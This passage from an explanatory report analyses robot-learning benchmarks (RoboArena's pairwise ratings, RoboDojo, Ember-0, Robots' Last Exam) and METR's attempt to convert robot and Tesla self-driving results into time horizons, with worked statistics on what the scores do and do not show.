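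All the laboratories use the same type of robot, a Franka Panda arm with a two-fingered gripper, a camera on the wrist and at least one more beside the arm. The arm stands on a wheeled table with adjustable height. Many universities already had this set-up because researchers had used it to record DROID, the dataset used to train or fine-tune the policies in the study.

Developers run their policies on their own computers, which receive the camera images over the internet and send back movement commands. A company can therefore enter a policy without handing over the trained network, but the organisers can't directly check whether a developer has changed the network since the last comparison. Sending data over the internet adds a delay, which hardly matters while the objects stay still but would matter for a task like catching a ball. Before a new policy joins, a trained evaluator tries it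 on a few tasks and stands ready to stop the arm.

A credit system is meant to maintain the supply of evaluators. For each comparison a team runs, it can request one that includes its own policy. Some institutions also donate evaluations to researchers who have no robot.

This design makes differences between labs matter less, because poor light or a worn gripper usually affects both policies in a comparison. If a condition affects one policy more, as camera position did in PhAIL, comparisons in other labs dilute the effect.

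### From preferences to ratings

RoboArena combines the preferences into pairwise ratings, which say only how policies stand relative to one another. The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model:

p(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B)

θ_A and θ_B are the abilities of the two policies, and σ is the logistic function that METR also uses for its time horizons. A program looks for the abilities that make the recorded results most likely. Two policies don't need to have met. If A usually beats C and C usually beats B, the model infers that A would usually beat B.

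Leaderboards mostly convert abilities to the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

p(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings of policies A and B. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, as it does in Playground's index of many robot benchmarks.

In early June 2026, the three highest-rated policies on RoboArena were Spirit v1.6, from the Chinese company Spirit AI, with 1,924 points, and Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy and DreamZero, with 1,881 and 1,763 (Feng 2026, *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking*). If these ratings follow the usual Elo scale, Spirit should win 72% of its comparisons with DreamZero, because a 161-point lead corresponds to odds of 10^(161/400), or about 2.5 to 1. It should win only 56% of its comparisons with Cosmos, which it leads by 43 points.

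A lead that small is hard to establish. Two policies would have to meet about 500 times to give an 80% chance of telling a true win rate of 56% from an even contest. After 100 comparisons against similar opponents, a policy's rating has a margin of error of about 70 points either way, even if the opponents' ratings are exactly right. Comparisons with other policies also help to separate the top two, but which one ranks first can easily be due to chance.

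### Adjusting for task difficulty

The Bradley–Terry model ignores the task. If both policies nearly always complete it, or neither can do it at all, the comparison provides little information about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore assume that each comparison belongs to one of several groups of tasks:

p(A beats B) = Σₜ νₜ · σ(θ_A + ψ_A,ₜ − τₜ) · [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,ₜ − τₜ)]

νₜ is the share of comparisons that belong to group t, and τₜ is how difficult that group is. ψ_A,ₜ adjusts for a policy that is unusually good or bad at one group, such as tasks with cloth. The first σ is the chance that A completes the task, and the square bracket is the chance that B fails. Multiplying them gives the chance that A succeeds where B doesn't, which the formula averages over the groups.

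Here is an invented example in which A and B have the same abilities throughout, and neither has a special strength:

| Task | A succeeds | B succeeds | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 3.9% | 1.0% | 3.8% | 1.0% | 95.2% |
| Medium | 66.7% | 33.3% | 44.4% | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| Easy | 97.3% | 90.0% | 9.7% | 2.4% | 87.8% |

On all three tasks, comparisons where only A succeeds are four times as common as those where only B succeeds. Difficulty changes how often just one of them succeeds, from more than half the time on the medium task to about one time in 20 on the hard one. A program that accounts for difficulty can treat a draw on a very hard or very easy task as weak evidence that two policies are equally good.

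The program infers each task's group from the preferences, by repeatedly estimating the groups and refitting the abilities and difficulties. With the default of 60 groups and seven policies, it fits nearly 550 numbers to 612 comparisons. Penalties keep the abilities and adjustments small, so the overall ranking can still be good, but the estimates for single groups are probably too uncertain to use. The formula also treats every win as a success against a failure, although evaluators regularly prefer one of two attempts that got equally far.

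### The 2025 study

The study covered all seven public policies known to work on this robot in unfamiliar places. Evaluators at seven universities in the United States, Canada and South Korea made 612 comparisons. After each one, they also ran the other five policies on the same task and scored their progress. The average progress scores from all 4,284 trials gave a reference ranking, which Atreya and colleagues call the "oracle".

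The ranking from the comparisons agreed with this reference better than a conventional test from an earlier paper did. That test used 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy, or 308 trials for seven policies. RoboArena produced a good ranking from 100 comparisons, which take 200 trials. Adjusting for task difficulty made the ranking more accurate than using either the plain Bradley–Terry model or Elo.

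The test somewhat favoured RoboArena. The reference ranking uses the same tasks as the comparisons, and two out of every seven of its trials are the comparisons themselves. The conventional test used other tasks, so it may disagree with the reference partly because it measured something else. Computing a ranking from some of the laboratories and checking how well it predicts results in the others would be more convincing. Still, 17 tasks in a few places are plausibly too few to rank policies that are meant to work anywhere. Gläßer and colleagues' results with IKEA shelves also suggest this.

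The number of comparisons needed also depends on the policies. Some of these seven were easy to tell apart because one family often froze and rarely finished a task. A larger pool of closely matched policies would need many more than 100 comparisons.

Because evaluators could choose any task, the study also gave an unusually broad picture of what robots could do in 2025. The policies coped well with different rooms, lighting and camera angles. They were fairly good at picking up, pushing and toppling things, but much worse at wiping, scooping, folding and anything that needed precise alignment. The strongest policy, π0-FAST, could put a blue cup in a yellow bowl, but it also moved when an evaluator told it to do nothing.

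### Growth in 2026

RoboArena has since grown to 3,883 evaluation sessions and 10,783 trials as of the 17 July 2026 data release, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026). These totals are consistent with the original study's 612 sessions of seven trials each plus about 3,270 ordinary comparisons of two trials each. If so, volunteers have added about 6,500 trials, more than three times as many as Toyota ran on physical robots. At five minutes per trial, that is about 540 hours of work, which would be a heavy load for one laboratory but is manageable for a network.

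RoboArena also released data in August 2025 and February 2026. The releases include the instructions, scores, preferences and evaluators' explanations, so outsiders can recompute the ratings with a different formula or check how much the ratings depend on any one group of tasks.

The leaderboard has also become commercially important. Nvidia, which helped develop RoboArena, launched its Cosmos 3 model on 1 June. Two days later, Spirit AI announced that it had taken first place. It also announced a 1.5 billion yuan ($222 million) funding round that day, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. Companies therefore care about small differences in rating, which RoboArena measures poorly.

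### Unfinished evaluations

In mid-June, Pertsch (2026), one of the organisers, wrote in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that they had seen "some evidence of benchmark manipulation" over the previous few weeks, partly thanks to tips from other roboticists. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that some teams had volunteered as evaluators but often didn't complete their assigned evaluations.

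If evaluators abandon comparisons at random, the ratings become less precise but not biased. The ratings become biased if evaluators abandon comparisons more often when a particular policy is losing. Suppose a policy wins half of its comparisons, and an evaluator who wants it to do well abandons a third of those it is about to lose. Its recorded win rate rises to 60%, which adds about 70 points to its rating, more than the gap between first and second place in early June. If this evaluator runs only a quarter of the policy's comparisons, the gain is about 15 points.

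Evaluators aren't supposed to know which policies they are running, but a team might recognise its own policy by how it moves or by the requests arriving at the team's computer during the trial. Abandoned comparisons are also hard to tell from technical faults. The server automatically cancels a comparison after a while if the evaluator's computer crashes or loses its connection, and an evaluator who walks away may look the same.

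Atreya and colleagues warned in 2025 that they hadn't tested RoboArena against evaluators who deliberately tamper with results by giving random preferences or writing misleading explanations. Unfinished evaluations are harder to spot than this tampering because every result that reaches the server can be genuine.

Pertsch wrote that the organisers had taken steps to protect the benchmark. The leaderboard now marks policies with few comparisons, and Spirit's was among them in June. The mark means that a rating is uncertain, not that the policy's developers did anything wrong. It helps readers avoid taking such a policy's first place too seriously, but it doesn't prevent selective stopping. To prevent that, the organisers could have another laboratory rerun every abandoned comparison and never assign a team its own policy to evaluate.

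The early June ratings predate Pertsch's notice, so affected comparisons may have influenced them. They are also six months old, and the top rankings were already changing quickly. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* adds that there were many more policies than evaluators could test thoroughly. It also finds that older robot policies, especially π0.5, remain competitive for longer than older language models do. This could mean robot policies are improving more slowly, but π0.5 also learned from tens of thousands of hours of robot data, which many newer competitors don't have.

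### Reading a trend from the ratings

Plotting the top RoboArena rating against time and extending the line can mislead a forecaster, because ratings have no natural zero. Adding 100 points to every policy would leave all the predicted win rates unchanged, so the method in the 2025 paper fixes the scale by setting the average ability to zero. Suppose three policies have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and a fourth joins with an ability of 2. The average rises by 0.5, and resetting it to zero lowers every old policy by 0.5, or 87 Elo points, even though none has become worse.

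A forecaster can solve this by plotting each new policy's lead over one old policy that stays in the pool. RoboArena suits this better than most physical tests, because keeping an old policy available only requires someone to keep its computer running and a few laboratories to keep the same type of arm. However, large leads are hard to measure. At 800 points, the new policy wins 99 comparisons out of 100, so another 100 comparisons barely help distinguish a true lead of 700 points from one of 900. The forecaster then has to add up smaller leads over a chain of intermediate policies, which accumulates the error in each.

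Even a perfectly measured lead wouldn't show how often a robot succeeds. In the table above, A leads B by 241 points whether A completes 3.9% of tasks or 97.3%. The policies that came second and third on RoboArena in June, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy and DreamZero, succeed in 36.8% and 25.7% of trials on Nvidia's simulated RoboLab test. RoboLab has its own tasks, so the two would have different success rates on RoboArena, but these results show that a policy near the top of a ranking can still fail most of the time.

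A progress score of 100 means a completed task whatever the other policy did, but the average score also depends on which tasks evaluators choose, and those can change. Atreya and colleagues consider it an advantage that tasks can become harder as policies improve, because the benchmark then never saturates. This also makes a trend in the scores harder to interpret. If evaluators move from putting cups in bowls to making sandwiches, the average progress score could stay at 50 for years while robots get much better.

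Tasks could also become easier. A comparison earns one credit whether it takes one minute or twenty, so a team that wants credits has a reason to choose tasks that are quick to run and reset. The two pressures may or may not cancel out.

Pairwise ratings are less sensitive to this drift, because both policies get the same task. If a newer policy has the same advantage on easy and hard tasks, a change in difficulty doesn't affect its lead, as in the table. In practice the advantage probably varies. Suppose a new policy beats an old one 60% of the time at picking and placing and 80% of the time at using tools. If 10% of the tasks involve tools, it wins 62% of all comparisons, a lead of 85 points. If evaluators later use tools in half of the tasks, it wins 70%, and its lead grows to 147 points although neither policy has changed. The adjustment for task groups is supposed to correct for such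 differences, but it would need far more comparisons per group than the 2025 study had.

Researchers can check for drift in the published data. In the 2025 study, a language model that can read images sorted the tasks into categories such as picking and placing, folding and tool use, and agreed with a human expert about 95% of the time. Researchers could sort later releases the same way to see whether the mix has changed. They could then calculate the lead over an old policy within each category and keep each category's weight fixed from year to year. Evaluators could still choose harder tasks within a category, such as those with smaller objects or more clutter. To measure that, the organisers could ask each laboratory to spend a small part of its time on a few tasks that never change, and publish the success rates.

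## RoboDojo: a shared real-robot test and how quickly its easy tasks were solved

RoboArena's evaluators can choose any task, so its ratings are a poor guide to how often a robot succeeds. In July 2026, researchers from 18 institutions, including the University of Hong Kong and the University of California, Berkeley, published a test called RoboDojo. Every policy attempts the same tasks on the same robots from the same starting positions, and the organisers publish success rates. The best policy completed 12.8% of its physical trials. By the end of November, a language model had scored 97% on the six easiest tasks in another evaluator's version of the test.

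### Eighteen tasks on three robots

*RoboDojo* describes 42 simulated tasks and 18 physical ones. The physical tasks use three two-armed robots, the ARX X5, the Piper and the Piper X, with six tasks for each. They include stacking bowls, hanging up mugs, plugging in a charger, taking Lego bricks apart and capping a pen. The simulated tasks are not copies of the physical ones, so the difference between a policy's simulated and physical scores doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap.

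A standard frame holds the arms, cameras and lights in fixed positions around the table. Evaluators reset each scene by matching it to a stored image, as Toyota's evaluators did. Policies can run on their developers' own computers, as in RoboArena. Each policy gets ten trials per task, 180 in total. Three evaluators score every trial without knowing which policy they are watching, and the organisers average their scores.

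A policy also earns marks for intermediate steps, so it gets a score out of 100 as well as a success rate. The two can differ widely. X-VLA scored 37 on the task of standing bottles upright, even though it didn't complete a single trial.

All policies train on the same 100 demonstrations per task, about 18 hours of recordings in total. As in LIBERO, the policies are tested on the same tasks they were trained on.

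The organisers have also tried to make the leaderboard hard to manipulate. A non-profit foundation maintains it, and no company funds or takes part in the official tests. Developers can see the standard layouts in advance, so the organisers run each policy on hidden layouts too, to catch any that work only on the public ones. Developers must release the trained network and the code to get a verified entry. This rule excludes the leading language models unless OpenAI and Anthropic release their networks.

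### The gap to human operators

These are the results for the five policies with the highest physical success rates, as of 3 July:

| | Physical success rate | Physical score | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 12.8% | 22.9 | 6.9% |
| InternVLA-A1 | 7.2% | 12.0 | 1.1% |
| GalaxeaVLA | 4.4% | 9.0 | 3.0% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 3.9% | 7.9 | 4.2% |
| X-VLA | 3.3% | 7.6 | 6.5% |
| Expert operators | 100% | 100 | 76.0% |

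The human reference comes from people who controlled the same arms remotely, each with more than 1,500 hours of practice. They completed every physical trial, so the policies' failures can't be due to the limits of the arms or grippers. In the simulator, experts wearing virtual-reality headsets succeeded only 76% of the time, so a policy with that score would match them even though it would seem to have plenty of room to improve.

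π0.5's 12.8% is 23 successes in 180 trials, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 18%. Eleven of the 23 came from stacking bowls and standing bottles upright. Its lead over InternVLA-A1, which had 13 successes, could be chance. On six of the 18 tasks, including the charger, the mugs and the pen, ten policies together didn't manage one success in 100 trials.

Across the ten policies tested on both halves of the benchmark, the physical and simulated success rates have a rank correlation of about 0.63. InternVLA-A1 came second on the physical robots but eighth in the simulator. The two halves use different tasks, so this gap doesn't necessarily reflect a flaw in the simulator.

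The simulated half shows how narrow the policies' skills were. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA had the highest overall success rate there, at 8.8%. When the organisers changed the backgrounds, lighting, clutter and objects on 12 of the tasks, its average score fell from 22.0 to 1.6. π0.5's score fell less, from 20.9 to 5.8.

### Language models as robot controllers

All of these policies are trained networks that output movements directly. The systems that overtook them in the autumn were general-purpose language models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth try, the model had painted a remarkably good copy.

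A coding agent controls a robot by writing programs, unlike a vision-language-action model. To pick up a cup, it writes a program that finds the cup in the camera image and uses a depth measurement to locate it in three dimensions. The program then converts the desired gripper position into joint angles, using a standard calculation called inverse kinematics, before moving the arm and closing the gripper. If the next image shows the cup still on the table, the agent can change the program and try again.

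The model doesn't have to run during the test. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports that a team used the model to develop programs for eight tasks, then ran each program 30 times on a two-armed robot without the model. The programs succeeded in 92.1% of trials (95% interval about 88% to 95%). Finished programs are fast and cost almost nothing to rerun, but the result shows only how well the model can program a robot for a known task, not whether the robot could follow a new instruction on the spot.

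When the model stays in control throughout, it can respond to surprises, but it is slow, and the score depends heavily on the software around it. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a test on RoboColiseum, a simulated test platform, in which researchers removed the feedback that told the model how far each movement had missed its target. Success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and average time per task rose from 32.5 to 58 minutes. In another test, the full system put a block into a box in all four layouts. Without a record of its earlier actions, it succeeded in only two, because after picking up the block it kept repeating the same failed movement.

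Results also depend on the robot's body. Anthropic tested its models on several kinds of robot and found that they couldn't control a humanoid without a pretrained policy. On a good run, a model could slowly walk a four-legged robot through a maze using tools it had written or downloaded. Claude Opus 4's average score across all these robots and tasks was 0.115, and the much newer Claude Mythos Preview's was 0.389.

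Language models and trained policies can also work together. GPT-6 Astra and π0.5 together succeeded in 48% of trials on part of RoboDojo, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026). π0.5 alone scored 12.8% on all 18 physical tasks, but part of the difference may come from which tasks the researchers picked.

### Robocurve's 97%

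The 97% score comes from Robocurve, a two-person company in San Francisco that wants to become the standard independent tester of robots. Its founders built Inspect Robots, an open-source program that connects language models and vision-language-action models to physical robot arms. They argue in Y Combinator's *Robocurve* that nobody knows how good anyone else's robots are, because laboratories mostly test their own.

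Robocurve ran its own version of the benchmark, called RoboDojo-RC. In November it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released that month, scored 97% on the six easiest tasks, and it retired the test.

The 97% can't be a plain success rate, because Astra succeeded in only 60% of trials on one of the six tasks. Even if it never failed at the other five, its average success rate would be at most

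(5 × 100% + 60%) / 6 ≈ 93.3%

The most likely explanation is partial credit, which the original RoboDojo also awards. If Astra was perfect on the other five tasks, it needed a score of 82 on the sixth to average 97. The successful 60% of trials contribute 60 points, so the other 40% must have averaged about 55 points each, which is plausible for a system that usually gets halfway before failing. The tasks may instead be weighted unequally. Without partial credit, the sixth task would have to make up only 7.5% of the total, rather than a sixth.

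The difference between score and success rate matters little for deciding whether to retire the test, since 93% is also close to the maximum, but it matters more for estimating how often the robot fails. A 97% score suggests one failure in 33 trials, while a 93% success rate means one in 15. If Robocurve kept RoboDojo's ten trials per task, Astra succeeded in at most 56 of 60 trials, and the 95% interval for that result is 84% to 97%.

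Extrapolating from July's 12.8% to November's 97% would also mislead a forecaster, because the July figure is a success rate that includes tasks no policy could do. In July, π0.5 already succeeded in 30% of trials on its six best tasks. Robocurve may have chosen a different six, and picking the best tasks afterwards inflates π0.5's success rate, but a rise from about 30% to at most 93% is a better first estimate of the improvement. That is still a very large gain for four months.

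### One in ten of the hardest tasks

On the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, the best language model succeeds about one time in ten. Playground estimates that each completed task takes about 30 minutes and uses $115 in tokens. These figures seem to include the failed attempts, because Playground calculates that a model succeeding nine times in ten would need only about 3 minutes and $12, "purely by failing less". A single attempt must therefore take about 3 minutes and cost about $11.50.

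Coding agents thus make tokens a larger expense than labor in robot tests. At five minutes per trial and $40 an hour, the person who resets the scene costs about $3.30 per trial, less than a third of what the model costs. Telling a success rate of 10% from one of 20% takes roughly 200 trials per policy, or about $2,300 in tokens for each language model. A vision-language-action model running on the laboratory's own computer would cost far less. Token prices may fall, and a finished program that runs without the model uses no tokens, but for now a thorough test of a language model on hard physical tasks would be expensive even with fewer people.

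### Ember-0: 480 physical trials in a day

XDOF, a company that builds robot infrastructure, found a similar jump on its own benchmark, Ember-0. The benchmark has 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, including tilting a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl and pulling a towel to bring a toy within reach. The company runs each task 30 times, and six robot stations in parallel can finish all 480 trials in a day. People then label the intermediate steps, missed grasps and collisions.

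量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in 41.2% in November. Each figure comes from 480 trials and has a margin of error of about four points, so the improvement is too large to be due to chance. The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. No model had done either before, and all 143 earlier valid trials of the T-shirt task had failed.

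Ember-0 is unusually useful for measuring a trend because the tasks stayed the same between the two tests and the score is a plain average of success rates. XDOF already expects models to saturate it soon. But two results from one company's models aren't enough to predict whether the next gain will be as large. The average may also rise unevenly because there are only 16 tasks. A task that goes from never working to always working adds 6.25 points, while gradual improvements in grasping may add very little.

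### Dishes and laundry

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models, previewed a physical test with robot arms in October and a simulated humanoid test in November. Its *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes the simulated test, which uses a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks range from playing a tune on a toy piano to watering plants.

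Each model first gets five practice trials per task and can write notes and programs for itself. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts, and can use only the files it wrote during practice. This resembles how a person would learn the job and prevents a model from succeeding by memorising one scene. A successful trial scores 100, and a failed one can earn partial credit.

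| | Score | Successes in 100 trials | Average credit for a failed trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 | 25 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 | 22 |

The last column follows from the other two. Astra's lead over Fable is probably real, but the difference between 43 and 41 successes could easily be due to chance.

The results vary widely from task to task. In every trial of the navigation task, every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package, and Astra was perfect on the piano, the abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. But in 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and in the laundry task they got nothing into the washing machine. A strict rule for success can't explain the laundry result, since even one sock in the drum would have counted as progress.

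GPT-6.2 Astra thus failed completely with simulated laundry in the same month that it spread out a real T-shirt for XDOF. XDOF's robot has two arms at a workstation, while the simulated humanoid has to walk and coordinate its fingers. Simulated cloth may also behave differently from real cloth. A forecaster who saw only one of these tests could conclude that language models can handle fabric or that they can't, depending on the test. It is safer to say that they sometimes can with a particular robot.

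### Robots' Last Exam: nine models, no completed jobs

Robots' Last Exam, which opened to the public on 28 November, tests whether a robot can do a whole job. Its developers selected 5,070 tasks that robots might do from a database of occupations, then used staff manuals, recipes and videos of workers to turn some of them into simulated jobs. One is making a latte, which involves grinding the coffee, pressing it down, brewing it, foaming the milk and pouring it. The model gets the information a new employee would have, but no step-by-step instructions, and the simulator checks the result.

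新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports the first results, for nine models on 16 jobs. In the main version, the model controls the Astribot S1, a two-armed robot on wheels. No model completed any job. In an easier version, the model controls two grippers that float freely in the air and a movable camera, so it doesn't have to account for joints or reach. Here Claude Fable 5.2 completed five jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one.

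The robot's body is clearly a large part of the difficulty. Its exact share is less certain, because each model tried each job only once, and a model that completes one job in six would still fail all 16 about 5% of the time. The team included a job only after a program with access to the simulator's internal data had completed it, which shows that the job is possible, though not necessarily with the Astribot's arms.

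The models did much better on single steps than on whole jobs. Opus 5.5 completed 48.75% of 80 separate sub-tasks but only two of the 16 whole jobs. The developers blame errors that carry over, such as badly pressed coffee that ruins the brewing. That surely happens, but there would be a similar drop even if each step succeeded or failed independently. If the sub-tasks are spread evenly, each job has five, and a model with a 48.75% chance at every step would complete a whole job 2.8% of the time, or on average less than half a job out of 16. Opus did somewhat better, probably because some jobs are much easier than others.

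Long jobs can therefore keep a test difficult even when models are good at each step, but scores can also rise quickly as models get better at each step. A model that completes each step 90% of the time would finish a five-step job 59% of the time. If it completed each step 98% of the time, it would finish the job 90% of the time. A score of zero doesn't mean that models are decades away from doing this work.

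The nine models also used the floating grippers in different ways. Fable spent 38% of its requests on programming and handling files, for example to make camera images easier to read. GPT-6.2 Astra wrote no programs on the long jobs and sent movement commands directly, so it wasn't strictly acting as a coding agent. Fable's approach took about five hours and 54 million input tokens per job, which helps explain why each job was attempted only once.

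The team compared its simulator with a physical robot on three tasks that conventional simulators handle badly: pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag. GPT-6 Astra wrote the control programs, and the team perfected them in the simulator before running them unchanged on a physical ARX robot. The programs succeeded in 85.6% of the physical trials, and the success rate on each task was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in the simulator. This is good evidence that the simulated liquids and bags behave fairly realistically. It doesn't show that the simulator ranks models correctly, because one model wrote all the programs and the test used a different robot from the main exam.

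### More tests, with short lives

There are now many shared tests. *RoboDojo* mentions RoboChallenge, a 2025 benchmark that also uses physical robots, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has a testing system called REAL. In October, RoboColiseum compared four language models in simulation. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 76.28%, and GPT-6 Astra came second with 75.99%. 新智元 reports that the language models beat dedicated robot policies at following instructions and at spatial understanding, but all four did worse than a dedicated policy called Paimon at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

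Central testing has solved some of the problems that made robot results hard to compare. RoboDojo's organisers got nearly the same success rates in three rounds of physical tests, and XDOF can run a model through its whole benchmark in a day. GPT-6.2 Astra had results on Ember-0, the simulated humanoid and Robots' Last Exam within eleven days of its release. Language models have made testing easier because one model can control many kinds of robot without new demonstrations, so testers don't have to wait for its developer to train it for a particular arm.

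The tests don't stay useful for long. Robocurve retired its six easy tasks about four months after RoboDojo came out, and XDOF expects the same to happen to Ember-0. The same has happened outside laboratories. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson invented a set of household challenges when he believed home robots were 15 years away, and robots beat them within months.

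However, benchmarks don't last long partly because of how people choose the tasks. Robocurve's retired test contained the easiest part of RoboDojo, and the hardest part still has plenty of room for improvement. A benchmark with a wide range of difficulty could last for years if its organisers keep the solved tasks and publish a success rate for each one. The solved tasks would still show whether a robot's reliability rises from 93% to 99% and beyond.

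RoboDojo's 18 physical tasks could serve this purpose, but the July and November results must first be put on a common scale. Robocurve's program already supports π0.5, and testing that model on the same tasks and arms as GPT-6.2 Astra would show how much of the rise from July to November came from the models. Testing π0.5 on all 18 tasks would take 15 hours, at ten trials per task and five minutes per trial.

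## METR's attempt to put driving and robot tasks on the time-horizon scale

Forecasters can't directly compare a success rate on RoboDojo with one on LIBERO or BEHAVIOR, because the tasks differ. METR's time horizon could serve as a common scale because it rates tasks by how long they take people, which can be measured for almost any task. In July 2025 METR applied it to existing benchmarks outside its own software tasks, including maths contests, computer use and questions about videos. It also applied it to RLBench, a simulated test for robot arms, and to Tesla's driving software.

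### Getting a horizon from a single score

METR normally fits two numbers to each system's results:

p(success) = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t))

As before, t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. Because the logarithms are base 2, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. The average slope on METR's software tasks is about 0.6, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

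To fit both numbers, METR needs separate scores for short and long tasks. Most public leaderboards give only an overall percentage, and many combinations of h and β would produce the same one. In those cases METR assumes the software slope of 0.6 and searches for the horizon that reproduces the score:

score = (1/N) · Σᵢ σ(0.6 · (log₂ h − log₂ tᵢ))

N is the number of tasks and tᵢ is the human time for task i. Raising h raises every term in the sum, so only one horizon fits.

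The result can depend heavily on the assumed slope. Here is an invented benchmark on which every task takes a person 10 seconds:

| Overall score | Horizon if β = 0.3 | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 80% | 4.1 minutes | 50 seconds | 22 seconds |
| 95% | 2.5 hours | 5 minutes | 55 seconds |

The slope also affects the trend. If scores rise from 50% to 95% in two years, the horizon doubles every 2.4 months with the shallowest slope and every 9.8 months with the steepest.

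METR tested the shortcut on benchmarks where it had more detailed data. On METR's own software tasks, the shortcut's estimates were within a factor of two of the original horizons, and usually within 25%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the slope was much steeper than 0.6, so the shortcut overstated how fast the horizon grew. METR (2026) later found that a single slope for all language models predicted their results on unseen software tasks better than a separate slope for each. Using one slope within a field therefore seems reasonable, but these results don't show that robots have the same slope as software.

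Even a fitted slope can give odd results. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve could then drop more steeply on long tasks. Robots fail at easy tasks much more often than language models do, so a robot's horizon could be even more sensitive to such failures.

### RLBench: demonstrations in place of human times

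In RLBench, a simulated robot arm does short tasks such as opening a drawer or screwing in a light bulb. METR took overall scores from the public leaderboard, which uses 18 tasks. It used the lengths of the benchmark's demonstrations, roughly 5 to 20 seconds, as the human times.

METR's written findings don't include a time horizon or doubling time for RLBench, and the data could hardly support a precise estimate of either. RLBench's demonstrations come from a motion planner, a program that computes a path for the simulated arm, so their length depends on how fast the arm moves. A person might be several times faster or slower.

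The narrow range of task lengths is a bigger problem. If a typical task takes 10 seconds, a policy that scores 80% gets a horizon of about 50 seconds and one that scores 90% gets about two minutes, even though neither has attempted a task longer than 20 seconds. METR warns that its shortcut can produce large errors this far from the typical task length. The first possible follow-up experiment it lists is to get results for individual tasks on RLBench and three other benchmarks, to check how strongly length and difficulty are related.

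### Tesla: from miles to minutes

Driving has no fixed list of tasks, so METR counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. A disengagement occurs when the driver takes over from the software. The data on Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software came from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with reports from two apps.

METR left out software versions with few recorded miles and gave city and highway miles equal weight. It then converted distance into time by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. The average speed over equal distances is 40 miles per hour, because the city half takes twice as long as the highway half.

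The last step turns the average time between disengagements into a horizon. If failures come at a constant rate, with an average of k minutes between them, the chance of driving t minutes without one is

p(no failure) = e^(−t/k)

Setting this to one half gives t = k · ln 2, or about 0.69k. An average of 100 minutes between failures therefore means a 50% horizon of 69 minutes. The average is longer than the horizon because a few very long failure-free drives raise it.

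By this measure, Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months, while software horizons were doubling every four to seven months. The driving estimate avoids the main weakness of the RLBench estimate, because time between failures is a meaningful measure without an assumed slope.

The horizon depends on what counts as a failure. Fortune (2025) reported in July that drivers using the latest version of FSD had a critical disengagement about every 340 miles. At 40 miles per hour, that is 8.5 hours, which gives a 50% horizon of 5.9 hours. FSD Community Tracker defines a disengagement as critical if it prevents something unsafe, such as an accident or running a red light. Taking over because the car is in the wrong lane is non-critical, and a light tap on the accelerator is only an "intervention". Counting every disengagement would give a shorter horizon, and METR's description doesn't specify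 which kinds it used.

The reports come from volunteers who choose when to use the software, and METR notes that they may use it only where they expect it to work. If they try it on harder roads as the software improves, the trend will understate progress. The volunteers can change too. Roth's *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* describes how the distance between critical disengagements appeared to rise 20-fold with version 14.1, then fell almost to the level of version 13 with 14.2.

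A 20-fold rise is 4.3 doublings, or about seven years of progress at METR's rate. The software seems unlikely to have improved that much and then lost nearly all of it in one update. A change in who was driving, where they drove, or what they reported is a more plausible explanation. METR draws its trend lines only through systems that beat every earlier horizon, so applying that rule to these figures would include the jump and leave out the fall.

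The estimate also covers only Tesla. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed for the same calculation. The 20-month doubling time is therefore a rough estimate for Tesla's software, and the best self-driving cars may have improved faster or slower.

### How much reliability changes the horizon

A car that needs help on half of its trips isn't much use without a driver. With a constant failure rate, the horizon for any required success rate p is

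t = k · ln(1/p)

The table shows this for an average of 100 minutes between failures. The last column keeps the same 69-minute horizon but uses METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.6.

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69 minutes | 69 minutes |
| 80% | 22 minutes | 14 minutes |
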